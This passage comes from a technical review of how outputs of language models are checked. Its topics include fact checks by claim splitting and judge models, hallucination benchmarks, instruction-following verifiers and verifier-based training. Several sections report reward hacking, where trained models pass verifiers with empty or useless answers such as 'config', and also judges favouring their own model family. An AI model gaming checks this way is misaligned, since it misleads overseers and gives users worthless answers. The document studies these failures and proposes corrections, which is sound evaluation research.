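For K = 5, the five-claim summary scores 0.60, the version without the two bad claims scores 0.75, and a single true sentence scores 0.33. This scoring discourages very short answers, but any five true claims score 1.0, however trivial. VeriFact (2025) compares the text with a list of facts it should contain, which can expose the missing side effects. But somebody has to prepare that list, so the check is no longer reference-free. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger report only precision because they think choosing K or a list of facts adds subjectivity.

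The score also depends on how finely the splitter divides the summary into claims. If one of the three supported claims is that the trial was "randomised, double-blind and placebo-controlled", a splitter could split it into three. Five of seven claims would then be supported, and the score would rise from 60% to 71% without any change to the summary.

Outright mistakes in splitting responses into claims seem uncommon. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking veterinary answers, found faults in 11 of the 120 segments inspected. Five had slightly changed the meaning, three were not fully split, two contained an unresolved pronoun or similar reference, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting the faults changed the affected segments' scores by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 averaged over all 120. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model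 Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response, and another 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense.

Both teams checked their own systems on small samples, but the results suggest that splitting mistakes barely affect an average over many texts. They matter more to someone who acts on individual verdicts. If the splitter changes "up to 214 patients" to "214 patients", the judge may give the right verdict on a claim the text never made.

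### What the judge can consult

The table compares what a judge could make of the two false or doubtful claims in the trial summary under three conditions.

| The judge has | "412 patients" | "Approved in Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | Passes unless the judge remembers the trial | Depends on what the judge remembers about the drug |
| The trial report | Contradicted, since the report gives 214 | Unsupported, since the report does not mention Japan |
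| Web search | Contradicted if the search finds the report or a reliable record of the trial | Supported or contradicted if the search finds a reliable record |

Search may confirm the Japanese approval even though the report does not support it. The company therefore has to decide whether it is checking faithfulness to the report or factuality before it chooses the evidence. Search can also find a news article that copied the wrong patient count, which would make the error appear to be supported.

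### Judging from memory

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, tried to improve judgements from memory by making the judge write out its criteria. Given a question and an answer, it picks several criteria, assigns them weights that add up to one, scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each and computes

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ.

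In one example, the question is where the 1948 Winter Olympics took place and the answer is Norway. The judge weights factual grounding at 60%, and temporal consistency and semantic precision at 20% each. It recalls that the Games were in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and gives the answer an overall score of 1. The system repeats the whole procedure five times and averages the results.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained for the task. Over four sets of questions, its average AUROC was 0.88 on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 on answers by Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, a simple self-evaluation prompt gave an AUROC of 0.56, adding the criteria raised it to 0.67, and training raised it further to 0.86.

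The training uses reference answers, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as needing no ground-truth labels. A program called BLEURT measures how similar each answer is to the reference and converts the result to a target score t from 1 to 10. The judge's reward is 1 − |s − t|/9, where s is the judge's score, so a score of 4 when the target is 7 gives a reward of 0.67. The main tests also used BLEURT to decide which answers were wrong. The judge may therefore have learned some of BLEURT's biases along with the facts.

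A further test supports this suspicion. When DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, supplied the labels instead of BLEURT, the method's AUROC on TriviaQA fell to 0.80, the same as that of SAPLMA, a probe that uses the answering model's hidden states. With BLEURT's labels, SAPLMA had trailed by 0.08. The new method still has the practical advantage of needing only text. For the trial summary, its usefulness would depend on whether a small model retained information about the trial from its training.

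### Judging against a supplied document

A judge model that is given the source doesn't have to rely on recall, but it can still flag too many claims as unsupported. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the RAGTruth dataset to compare several ways of using a source document. RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and business descriptions that older models wrote from supplied material, with human labels for unsupported content.

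The first three methods in the table use the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fourth is a smaller model trained specifically for the task. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The last column averages F1 over the three kinds of text.

| Method | Precision on summaries | Recall on summaries | F1, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the document and the whole response | 38% | 93% | 61.6 |
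| Judge checks one claim at a time | 46% | 88% | 65.7 |
| Judge also queries a database built from the document | 56% | 84% | 71.3 |
| RAG-HAT, with special training | 78% | 60% | 78.0 |

The plain judge missed 7% of the faulty summaries, but more than 60% of its alarms were false according to the human labels. Claim splitting and the database each reduced false alarms but missed a few more errors. RAG-HAT raised far fewer false alarms but missed 40% of the faulty summaries. A company where people review every flagged summary might prefer the plain judge, while one that automatically discards flagged summaries might prefer RAG-HAT.

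In the database method, the model first turns the document into tables. For the trial report, one table might list the number of patients as 214. The model then writes a database query in SQL for each claim in the summary and compares the result with the claim. A query for the number of patients returns 214, which contradicts the summary's figure of 412. A query for approvals in Japan returns nothing, either because the report does not mention one or because the model left it out of the tables. The final judgement therefore also draws on the original text.

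Vukovic and colleagues inspected the databases for 150 documents and found that 128 of the databases contained everything in the source. The system gave a wrong verdict in 8 of these 128 cases (6%) and in 8 of the 22 cases with an incomplete database (36%). Relying on database results alone gave an F1 of only 39.7. The full method uses five successive prompts and roughly five times as much input text as a plain judgement.

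The gain from the database also depended on the judge. The database raised F1 from 64.9 to 67.2 for Qwen3 and from 64.3 to 65.4 for Llama 3.3 70B, but made no real difference for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, which scored 68.7 without it. Most of the ten-point improvement with Gemini came from reducing that model's excessive flagging. Llama flagged too little, with a precision of 78% and a recall of 55% on the plain prompt. Changing the judge can therefore shift the balance between false alarms and missed errors as much as changing the method.

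### Six methods on 24 questions

*HalluScan* compares supplied evidence, retrieved evidence and a judge model on the same answers, along with three methods that use only the model that wrote them. Four open models answered eight questions from each of three collections. The average AUROCs were:

- **Entailment against the supplied context:** 0.88
- **Entailment against retrieved passages:** 0.66
- **The model's rating of its own answer:** 0.57
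- **Agreement between two samples:** 0.56
- **Judge model:** 0.55
- **Semantic entropy of two samples:** 0.45

The entailment methods split an answer into claims and use an NLI model to estimate how strongly a passage supports each one. The retrieval version multiplies this estimate by the passage's relevance score. If a passage supports a true claim with a probability of 0.95 but has a relevance score of 0.5, the claim's support drops to 0.48. That may be one reason retrieval did so much worse, though a failed search would have the same effect.

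These figures are too uncertain to justify choosing one method over another. The eight answers, four of them wrong, form only 16 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so each pair changes the AUROC by 0.0625, which is also the lowest result in the study. Entailment's perfect score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is also hard to interpret because those questions do not come with a passage to check against. Two samples are too few to test semantic entropy fairly. The study warns readers to treat the specific values with caution.

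The judge's poor result in *HalluScan* conflicts with the high recall of the judge tested on RAGTruth, which had a document for every response. *HalluScan* used a different model as the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, which relied on whatever context was available and its general knowledge. The two results do not show how much each difference mattered.

### HaluCheck: fourteen models and planted errors

Qiu and colleagues built a much larger test, HaluCheck, which contains nearly 43,000 pairs of sound and faulty samples in English and Chinese. They planted the errors so they would know exactly where each one was. They first examined which details models get wrong in practice and found especially high error rates for numbers and dates. They then defined three kinds of alteration for factual text: attributing something to the wrong person, place or organisation; changing a number or date; and inventing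 a plausible detail. The two faults in the trial summary would fit the second and third kinds.

Three models from different developers altered Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. In one passage, an Israeli music duo became Norwegian. Each sample had to receive a high quality score from all three models. The researchers also inspected 100 samples from each part of the collection and confirmed the label of every text sample.

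Fourteen models then judged a balanced selection without being given evidence. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point. The table shows the English results for six of them. The fourth column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out the uncertain answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Uncertain | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | F1 for locating errors | Located errors corrected | Accuracy on agent records |
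|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 17% | 92% | 73% | 86% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 1% | 82% | 60% | 73% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 9% | 74% | 47% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 16% | 75% | 43% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 56% | 84% | 43% | 57% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 0% | 54% | 25% | 15% | 67% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the most accurate model in Chinese, at 84%, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Since half of the samples were faulty, a model that gave the same answer every time would score 50%. GPT-5 Mini scored 65% overall, but it gave no verdict on more than half of the texts and was correct on 84% of the rest. Someone who can send the uncertain cases to a person might prefer it to GPT-5.4, which scored higher.

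Finding the exact error was harder than noticing that a text contained one. The correction rate covers only errors that the model had already located, so the model found and fixed a smaller share of all planted errors. Multiplying the last two text scores gives a rough estimate of that share, 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27% for GPT-5.4, so automatic correction by GPT-5.4 would leave most of the errors in place.

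The models' average recall was 88% for obvious alterations, 77% for moderate ones and 82% for subtle ones. Subtle errors were surprisingly easier to detect than moderate ones, possibly because a "subtle" passage could contain many small changes. An example about a popular song changes a songwriter, two dates, a catalogue number and a chart run, and adds an invented citation, so a judge that recognises any of these will flag the text.

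A separate part of HaluCheck describes people, places and customs that do not exist. On the English samples, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 53%, compared with 97% for GPT-5 Mini. The difference comes from the scoring, which gives half a point for answering "uncertain". Gemini gave that answer 93% of the time and flagged the rest, while GPT-5 Mini flagged nearly everything. Neither accepted any invented entity as real, and none of the fourteen models accepted more than 7%. Because all the samples in this part are false, the test cannot measure how often the same models would reject a real but obscure person.

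### Records of what an agent did

HaluCheck also contains records of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a search engine. For these records, the judge sees the evidence, because each record includes the user's request, the tool definitions and the tools' results. In one example, a database returns 5 for an author's identifier, but the agent reports 8.

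Even so, the best accuracy was 72.36% in English (GPT-5.4) and 64.55% in Chinese (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Several models scored almost exactly 50% in Chinese. On average, the models detected 84% of the records in which the agent misread a result, 82% of those with a faulty tool call, and 73% of those with an unfounded assumption in the plan. For example, an agent might decide to search Australian films first because the actor is Australian, which is questionable but not as plainly wrong as reading 5 as 8.

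Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. When Qiu and colleagues checked the agent records by hand, they judged 92% of the English alterations and 84% of the Chinese ones valid, compared with about 98% for factual text. Long records also give a judge more chances to lose track of the user's request.

### Reasoning, search and further training

Qiu and colleagues tried three ways of improving the judges. The first was to let five Qwen3 models reason before answering, which helped them locate and correct errors in factual text. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that LG televisions, not Samsung's, use the webOS operating system, which revealed that a sentence had been altered. On the invented entities, the models gave a definite verdict more often when they reasoned first.

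Web search generally helped more than reasoning. It made models better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and reduced the number of uncertain answers. Weaker models gained the most, but some of them still did worse with search than the best models did without it. A judge has to recognise which search results concern the right person or event, and a weak model may fail to do this even when the search finds them.

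The third approach was to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 5,000 HaluCheck examples. Both models improved on new HaluCheck samples. On other researchers' datasets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. The training probably taught them patterns specific to HaluCheck's planted errors, as well as something about errors in general.

### Planted and natural errors

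A model's own errors may be harder for another model to catch than planted ones. Models often learn from similar text, so the judge may have learned the same falsehood that caused the error, and accept it. A planted error usually replaces a fact that the judge may have learned well, and the alteration can also leave traces in the wording. In HaluCheck these traces seem slight. A language model's perplexity was 12.1 on the altered English texts and 11.1 on the originals, and there was almost no difference in Chinese.

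Qiu and colleagues also ran the fourteen judges on 400 texts from collections of natural errors and on 693 agent records from another benchmark. The judges' accuracy on planted errors correlated with their accuracy on natural errors at 0.95 for English text and 0.87 for Chinese. For English agent records the correlation was only 0.17, although for recall it was 0.87. HaluCheck is therefore a good guide to which model judges factual text better, but not to which is more accurate on agent records.

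A high correlation doesn't mean that the judges are equally accurate on natural errors. If every judge did 15 points worse on natural errors, the correlation would still be perfect.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also be lenient towards text from its own model or from a related one. Measuring this is difficult, because a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by having different judges rank the same answer. Eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The bias for one answer is

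D = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

D is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the others place an answer fourth and its own model places it second, D is 2. D averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Removing the list of scoring criteria did not eliminate this bias, and revealing the names of the models reduced it by only 0.09 places. The bias was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

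The preference extends to other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare pairs of answers, with no model judging its own output. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

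Comparing each judge's support rate for its own family with its average for the others would have been misleading, because the families' answers differed in quality. The Qwen judge's average for the other families was 46%, 16 points below its rate for Qwen, but much of that gap exists because Qwen's answers were better. The Yi judge overrated Yi's weak answers, so it supported them about as often as those of other families and would have looked fair.

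*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong evidence that judges gave lower failure rates to models from their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. It compared each judge's verdicts across families, so differences in quality could hide a preference. The judges were also deciding whether a response was acceptable, a judgment that may be less prone to bias. By contrast, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models that process images as well as text all favoured their own output, even without reference answers.

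Familiar wording may account for some of the preference. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave each token of a related model's text about twice the probability, on average, that they gave to tokens from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this correlation does not prove the cause. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55% of comparisons. A judge that checks one claim at a time avoids this order effect because it does not compare two answers.

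None of these studies measured leniency towards individual false claims. Their rankings mix accuracy with usefulness, completeness and style, so the bias in a fact check could be much larger or smaller. Shared errors are a further reason to expect some bias, since a model that has wrongly learned that a drug is approved in Japan may both write that claim and pass it. Tan and colleagues found that different models tend to repeat different errors, which suggests using a judge from another model family, especially when the judge has no document to consult.

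## Tests of instructions that a program can check

If a prompt asks for a summary of at most 60 words, a program can check the length without a reference summary or other evidence, because the limit is in the prompt. A judge model, by contrast, needs evidence to decide whether a trial enrolled 214 patients or 412. Programs that check instructions take very little compute and always return the same result for the same text. But they can contain mistakes, and they can pass a useless answer.

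### A verifier for the trial summary

A short Python program covers the company's rules on format and length:

```python
import json

def count_words(value):
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        return sum(count_words(v) for v in value.values())
    if isinstance(value, list):
        return sum(count_words(v) for v in value)
    return len(str(value).split())

def check(output, limit=60):
    try:
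        data = json.loads(output)
    except ValueError:
        return {"json": False, "length": None}
    return {"json": True, "length": count_words(data) <= limit}
```

The program tries to parse the output as JSON. If that fails, it reports a format violation and does not check the length. If it succeeds, it splits the text in each field at the spaces and counts the words across all fields. For the trial summary, it returns "True" for JSON and "False" for length, because the summary has 71 words and the limit is 60.

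Even this program depends on choices that the prompt doesn't specify. When counting words, it ignores field names such as "patients" and counts "double-blind" as one word. It doesn't use the simpler method of splitting the raw output at spaces, because `{"patients":214,"year":2023}` would then count as one word. The program also accepts the bare number 214, which is valid JSON. A company that wants particular fields has to add a schema, which lists the required fields and their types.

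### IFEval

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) turned checks of this kind into a standard test called IFEval. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as "answer with at most N words", "do not include these keywords", "use no commas" and "finish with this exact phrase". They built the prompts by appending one to three random instructions to each basic request. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand.

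IFEval reports both the share of instructions the model followed and the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. The second figure is lower. For example, a model that follows each instruction 84% of the time, independently of the others, will follow every instruction in a prompt with three instructions only 59% of the time.

Both figures come in a strict and a loose version. Suppose a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the last five words in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text make an exact comparison fail, although most people would accept the email. Loose scoring therefore tests the original response and the seven versions produced by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. It counts an instruction as followed if any of the eight passes.

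| Model | Prompts, strict | Instructions, strict | Prompts, loose | Instructions, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Loose scoring can pass responses that break their instructions. Zhou and colleagues warn that removing a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit. Because each instruction may pass on a different version of the response, a response can get full marks when no single version satisfies the whole prompt. For example, if the first line of the 71-word summary contained 12 words, the complete text would pass the JSON test, and the 59 words left after removing that line would pass the length test.

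Whether to use strict or loose scoring depends on who or what will use the output. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after the preamble "Sure, here is the answer:". This response fails under strict scoring and passes under loose scoring. A person would skip the preamble, but software that expects JSON would reject the whole response.

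### IFBench and current scores

By 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of instruction. They wrote a new test, IFBench, with 58 other types and 300 prompts based on requests from real users. One instruction is to write twice as many statements as questions, and another is to use every standard punctuation mark at least once. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

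Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose hard instructions for IFBench, so a low score does not by itself show that a model has merely learned IFEval's instructions. Better evidence comes from their training experiments, in which they trained a model on IFEval's instructions but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. It did worse than a model trained on the test's range, so some of what models learn from such training is specific to the numbers used.

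IFBench scores have since risen a great deal. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 at 83.3%, and Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. The company runs each of 294 prompts five times and scores the responses by fixed rules. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had already dropped IFBench from its overall index in June because the test no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. The best of these models still fails about one prompt in six. Given what happened with IFEval, its success rate on a company's own unusual rules could be considerably lower.

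### Stacks of up to twenty instructions

Both tests put only a few instructions in each prompt, whereas a company's standing prompt may contain a dozen or more. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) measured the effect of adding more instructions. They wrote 24 instructions and used the 22 that code can check, such as valid JSON, at most 50 words, at least 150 words, exactly five bullet points, no capital letters and at least two named sources. They drew 30 random sets at each of seven sizes and paired each set with ten requests for advice, so each model wrote about 300 responses per size, at a temperature of zero.

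The table shows the average share of its instructions that a response followed.

| Instructions in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

With five instructions, the three models were almost equal, so a test with short prompts would not have revealed the gap between them at twenty. The ranking also depended on the task. When asked to write code, GPT-5-mini followed 44% of twenty instructions, Sonnet followed 45%, and Gemini followed 34%.

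Compliance fell most for rules about format and length, and least for rules about wording. Compliance with bans on question marks and on the word "however" held up particularly well, perhaps because a model's output often meets them even without the instruction.

### Impossible pairs and avoidable conflicts

Part of the fall was unavoidable, because Anand and Chattaraj did not remove contradictory instructions from their stacks. Of the 231 possible pairs, 15 are logically impossible. One combines a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Nine involve JSON, since an output that is a JSON object cannot also contain Markdown headings or start with "Answer:". Three combine a ban on capital letters with a fixed phrase that starts with one, and the last two combine a fixed opening or closing line with an instruction to wrap the whole response in a code block.

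These pairs limit what a perfect model could achieve. Ignoring four of the 22 instructions (JSON, lower case, the code block and one of the two word limits) would remove every impossible pair. Judging by these pairs alone, a response could therefore follow 16 to 18 instructions in a stack of twenty, or 80 to 90%. All three models did much worse.

When instructions contradict each other, the model's choice of which to follow also affects how many it breaks. Choosing JSON can mean breaking nine other instructions. In one response to eight instructions, GPT-5-mini wrote valid JSON and broke four of the others. The paper attributes all four failures to the JSON instruction, but its list of instructions that can't be followed together pairs JSON with only two of the four. The other two asked for lower case and a short first line, and the model could have followed both by writing the JSON in lower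 case with a line break after the opening brace.

To find such avoidable conflicts, Anand and Chattaraj tested every pair and computed

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the rates at which the model follows each instruction alone, and P(A and B) is the rate at which it follows both when they appear together. Sonnet always produced valid JSON when that was the only instruction, and it gave three numbered citations 90% of the time. If the two did not interfere, it should have managed both 90% of the time. It managed both only 10% of the time, an interaction of −0.80. Asked for exactly five bullet points and a section of assumptions, it never satisfied both, although it always satisfied either one alone.

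The paper reports that about 12% of the satisfiable pairs conflict in this way, which matches its count of 26 out of 216 pairs for Sonnet. However, its 95% confidence interval is 4.6% to 11.6%, which excludes 12%, so the interval is unreliable. The corresponding counts were 34 pairs for Gemini and 23 for GPT-5-mini, and all three counts depend on the rule for deciding when a difference is significant. The data are stronger evidence that many avoidable conflicts exist than they are for any exact share.

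Conflicts between pairs of instructions also cannot explain the whole decline, since GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts and the steepest fall. The number of instructions must matter too. Each constraint may receive too little attention, which experiments on the internals of smaller models have linked to violations, but this study did not look inside the models.

Anand and Chattaraj then tried to repair the prompts by having Sonnet rewrite each stack once, grouping related instructions, merging overlapping ones and stating which takes priority in a conflict. For stacks of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's follow rate by 11.0 percentage points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's fell by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Adding filler text or only reordering the instructions helped the two weaker models much less. They did not compare the rewritten prompts with prompts written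 by a competent person, and rewording cannot help a model follow two instructions that are impossible to satisfy together.

A prompt's author can catch contradictions earlier by checking that at least one answer passes every verifier. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) did this in *MM-IFEval-Pro* when building a test for models that read images. They had a model answer each draft prompt and kept only the prompts whose answers met every constraint. This removes impossible combinations of constraints, but also any possible ones that were too hard for that model.

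### Mistakes in the verifiers

A verifier applies the rule its programmer wrote, which may differ from the rule in the prompt. During a pilot for the stacking experiment, Anand and Chattaraj reviewed their verifiers and made the formatting rules more lenient, for example by accepting any kind of list marker. The changes reversed 8.0% of the verdicts. An error of that size could hide a real difference between two models.

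A later audit compared 19 of the verifiers with human verdicts and found a bug in the check that a title, meaning the first line, has at most ten words. When a response opened with a code block marker, the program treated the marker as the title and passed the response. After a correction, 18 verifiers agreed with people on every label. The remaining verifier, which checks for named sources, wrongly failed three of 15 responses.

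The audit used only 15 to 31 labels per verifier, so perfect agreement is limited evidence that a verifier is accurate. A program that is wrong 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of judging all 15 random cases correctly. The other three verifiers had only spot checks.

A program can also make errors when the text is in a different language. The word counter above splits text at spaces, so it would count a long Chinese paragraph without spaces as one word and pass it under any word limit. Xiao and colleagues therefore count words in English and characters in Chinese, using separate programs with different rules for finding the ends of sentences.

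Researchers increasingly have language models write the verifiers, which makes it easy to cover thousands of constraints. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, required each generated program to score above 80% on six test cases, so a program that got one wrong was still accepted, with a score of 83%. The model also wrote the test cases, so a misunderstanding of the constraint could affect both the program and its tests. Such errors may be tolerable in training data, where one bad rule affects only a small share of the examples. For a rule that decides which summaries a company releases, a programmer should at least test the awkward cases by hand.

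### Answers that pass but say almost nothing

An empty pair of braces, `{}`, meets all three of the company's constraints. It is valid JSON, has fewer than 60 words and does not name the sponsor. But it leaves out the entire trial, and no correction to the word counter would reveal this.

Leading models sometimes give answers nearly as empty. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three judge models rate from 1 to 10 how well IFBench responses answered the underlying request. The judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33 when the prompt had no constraint. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which the verifier passed and the judges rated 2.00. Among the models tested, those that complied most with constraints tended to give the worst answers,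 though all of them answered well without constraints.

Following some instructions unavoidably lowers the quality of a response. A summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will be worse, however good the model is. But a model asked to include five numbers can still give a good answer.

*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, scores a response zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, regardless of which explicit instructions it follows. This rule would catch a page of repeated keywords but might miss a short, coherent sentence that does not answer the question.

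### How training on verifiers can make answers worse

Verifiers are also useful in training, where they can score millions of responses with little compute. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward is usually the share of constraints that a response meets.

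Pyatkin and colleagues found that this raised the scores of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, both scored by verifiers. However, its score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, a prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and also required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned a price. This is reward hacking, in which training improves the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

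Yoon and colleagues measured the trade-off in five settings, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, training on verifiers raised compliance on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93% and lowered answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96. One prompt asked for a list defining four musical forms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model put "!?!?" before each name but defined none of the forms. When asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, it replied "config".

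A judge model scored quality without taking the constraint into account. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where a response had failed the constraint before training and passed afterwards. Some of that drop could be due to the judge penalising the odd formats that users had asked for. But quality also fell by 1.26 points where the responses had passed both before and after training, and the constraint cannot explain that drop because it was satisfied both times.

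### A correction based on likelihood

The correction that Yoon and colleagues propose, called CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and response y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The first factor is the probability that the response satisfies the constraints, which a verifier measures. The second is the probability of the response given the request without the constraints, which ordinary verifier training leaves out. For example, "Config" satisfies the word limit but is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

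CALIF estimates the second factor with the model as it was before this training. It takes the average log-probability per token,

ℓ(y) = (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens in the response. Simply rewarding a high ℓ backfired, because repetitive text is very predictable. In the smallest model, responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and quality dropped from 3.98 to 1.91.

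CALIF therefore rewards a range of values. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The values of ℓ for these two answers, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, become the lower and upper ends of the range. With r for the share of constraints met, the reward is:

- r if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1 if ℓ lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the response meets at least one constraint
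- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9. A response that meets every constraint receives a reward of 1.1 if its ℓ is −1.2, 1.0 if its ℓ is −5 (improbable text), and 0 if its ℓ is −0.3 (predictable text). Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the 0.1 bonus can favour a proper answer over an empty one when both pass. An empty answer that passes still receives a higher reward than a good answer that fails, so the correction reduces the incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it.

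With CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.59 while compliance rose to 34.64%. Compliance rose less than half as much as it did with ordinary verifier training, but some of that larger gain came from answers like "config". On tests with broader criteria, CALIF did better than the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary verifier training did so in 14. The evidence comes only from small models, and judge models again supplied the quality scores.

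Another approach also scores the answer itself. Pyatkin and colleagues gave a bonus to compliant responses that a reward model rated highly and a penalty to those it rated poorly. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30%, only a few points above where it had started.

*VerIF* (2025) trained a model with rewards from code for some constraints and from a judge model for the others. The model scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% after training with the judge alone and 74.7% with code alone. On CFBench, which relies on a judge model, the scores were 72%, 73% and 59% respectively. Code alone was the weakest reward on both tests, even though IFEval contains only instructions that code can check.

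### Restricting what the model can write

Software can also prevent format errors while the model is writing. In restricted decoding, a program keeps track of the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token t in A is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over the tokens u in A.

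After `{"patients":`, for example, a schema that requires a whole number allows digits but no letters. If the software is correct and the model finishes its output, the result will be JSON with the required fields and types. An output that reaches the token limit before it is complete can still be cut off and unparseable.

The guarantee covers only the rules that the software enforces. Most schemas do not limit the total number of words, so the trial summary could be valid JSON and still have 71 words. Forcing the text to end after the sixtieth word would satisfy the limit but might cut a sentence in half. Restricting the output to JSON also makes it impossible to follow an instruction elsewhere in the prompt to use Markdown headings.

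The restriction also does not make the content true, since 412 and 214 both satisfy the schema. It can even produce an unsupported statement that the model would otherwise have avoided. Suppose the trial report does not give the number of patients, and the model would write "unknown" with a probability of 60%, 412 with 25% and 214 with 15%. If the schema accepts only whole numbers, the model can no longer write "unknown", and the probability of 412 rises to 62.5%. The output then contains a definite number with no sign of doubt. A schema that also accepts "null", JSON's marker for a missing value, lets the model abstain.

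Format rules may also make models reason less well. Pyatkin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhi Rui Tam and others as evidence of this. One way to reduce the risk is to let the model work in free text and restrict only a final step that copies the answer into JSON. The copying step can introduce errors, so fact checks should use the final JSON.

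## Tests of instructions that need judgement or a record of the work

Suppose the company adds three instructions to its prompt: write for patients, do not reveal the sponsor even indirectly, and read all the trial documents before writing. A program can count the words in the summary, but it can't check any of these instructions from the text. A person or a judge model has to decide whether the summary suits patients and hides the sponsor, because both depend on what the words mean to a reader. Only a record of the work can show whether the model read every document before writing.

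### Turning a prompt into questions

The usual way to assess meaning is a checklist, which researchers also call a rubric. Someone turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions that each cover one requirement, and a judge model answers them one at a time. For the trial summary, the questions might be:

- Would a reader without medical training understand every sentence?
- Is the tone neutral?
- Does the summary give the main result?
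- Does the summary keep the sponsor's identity hidden?

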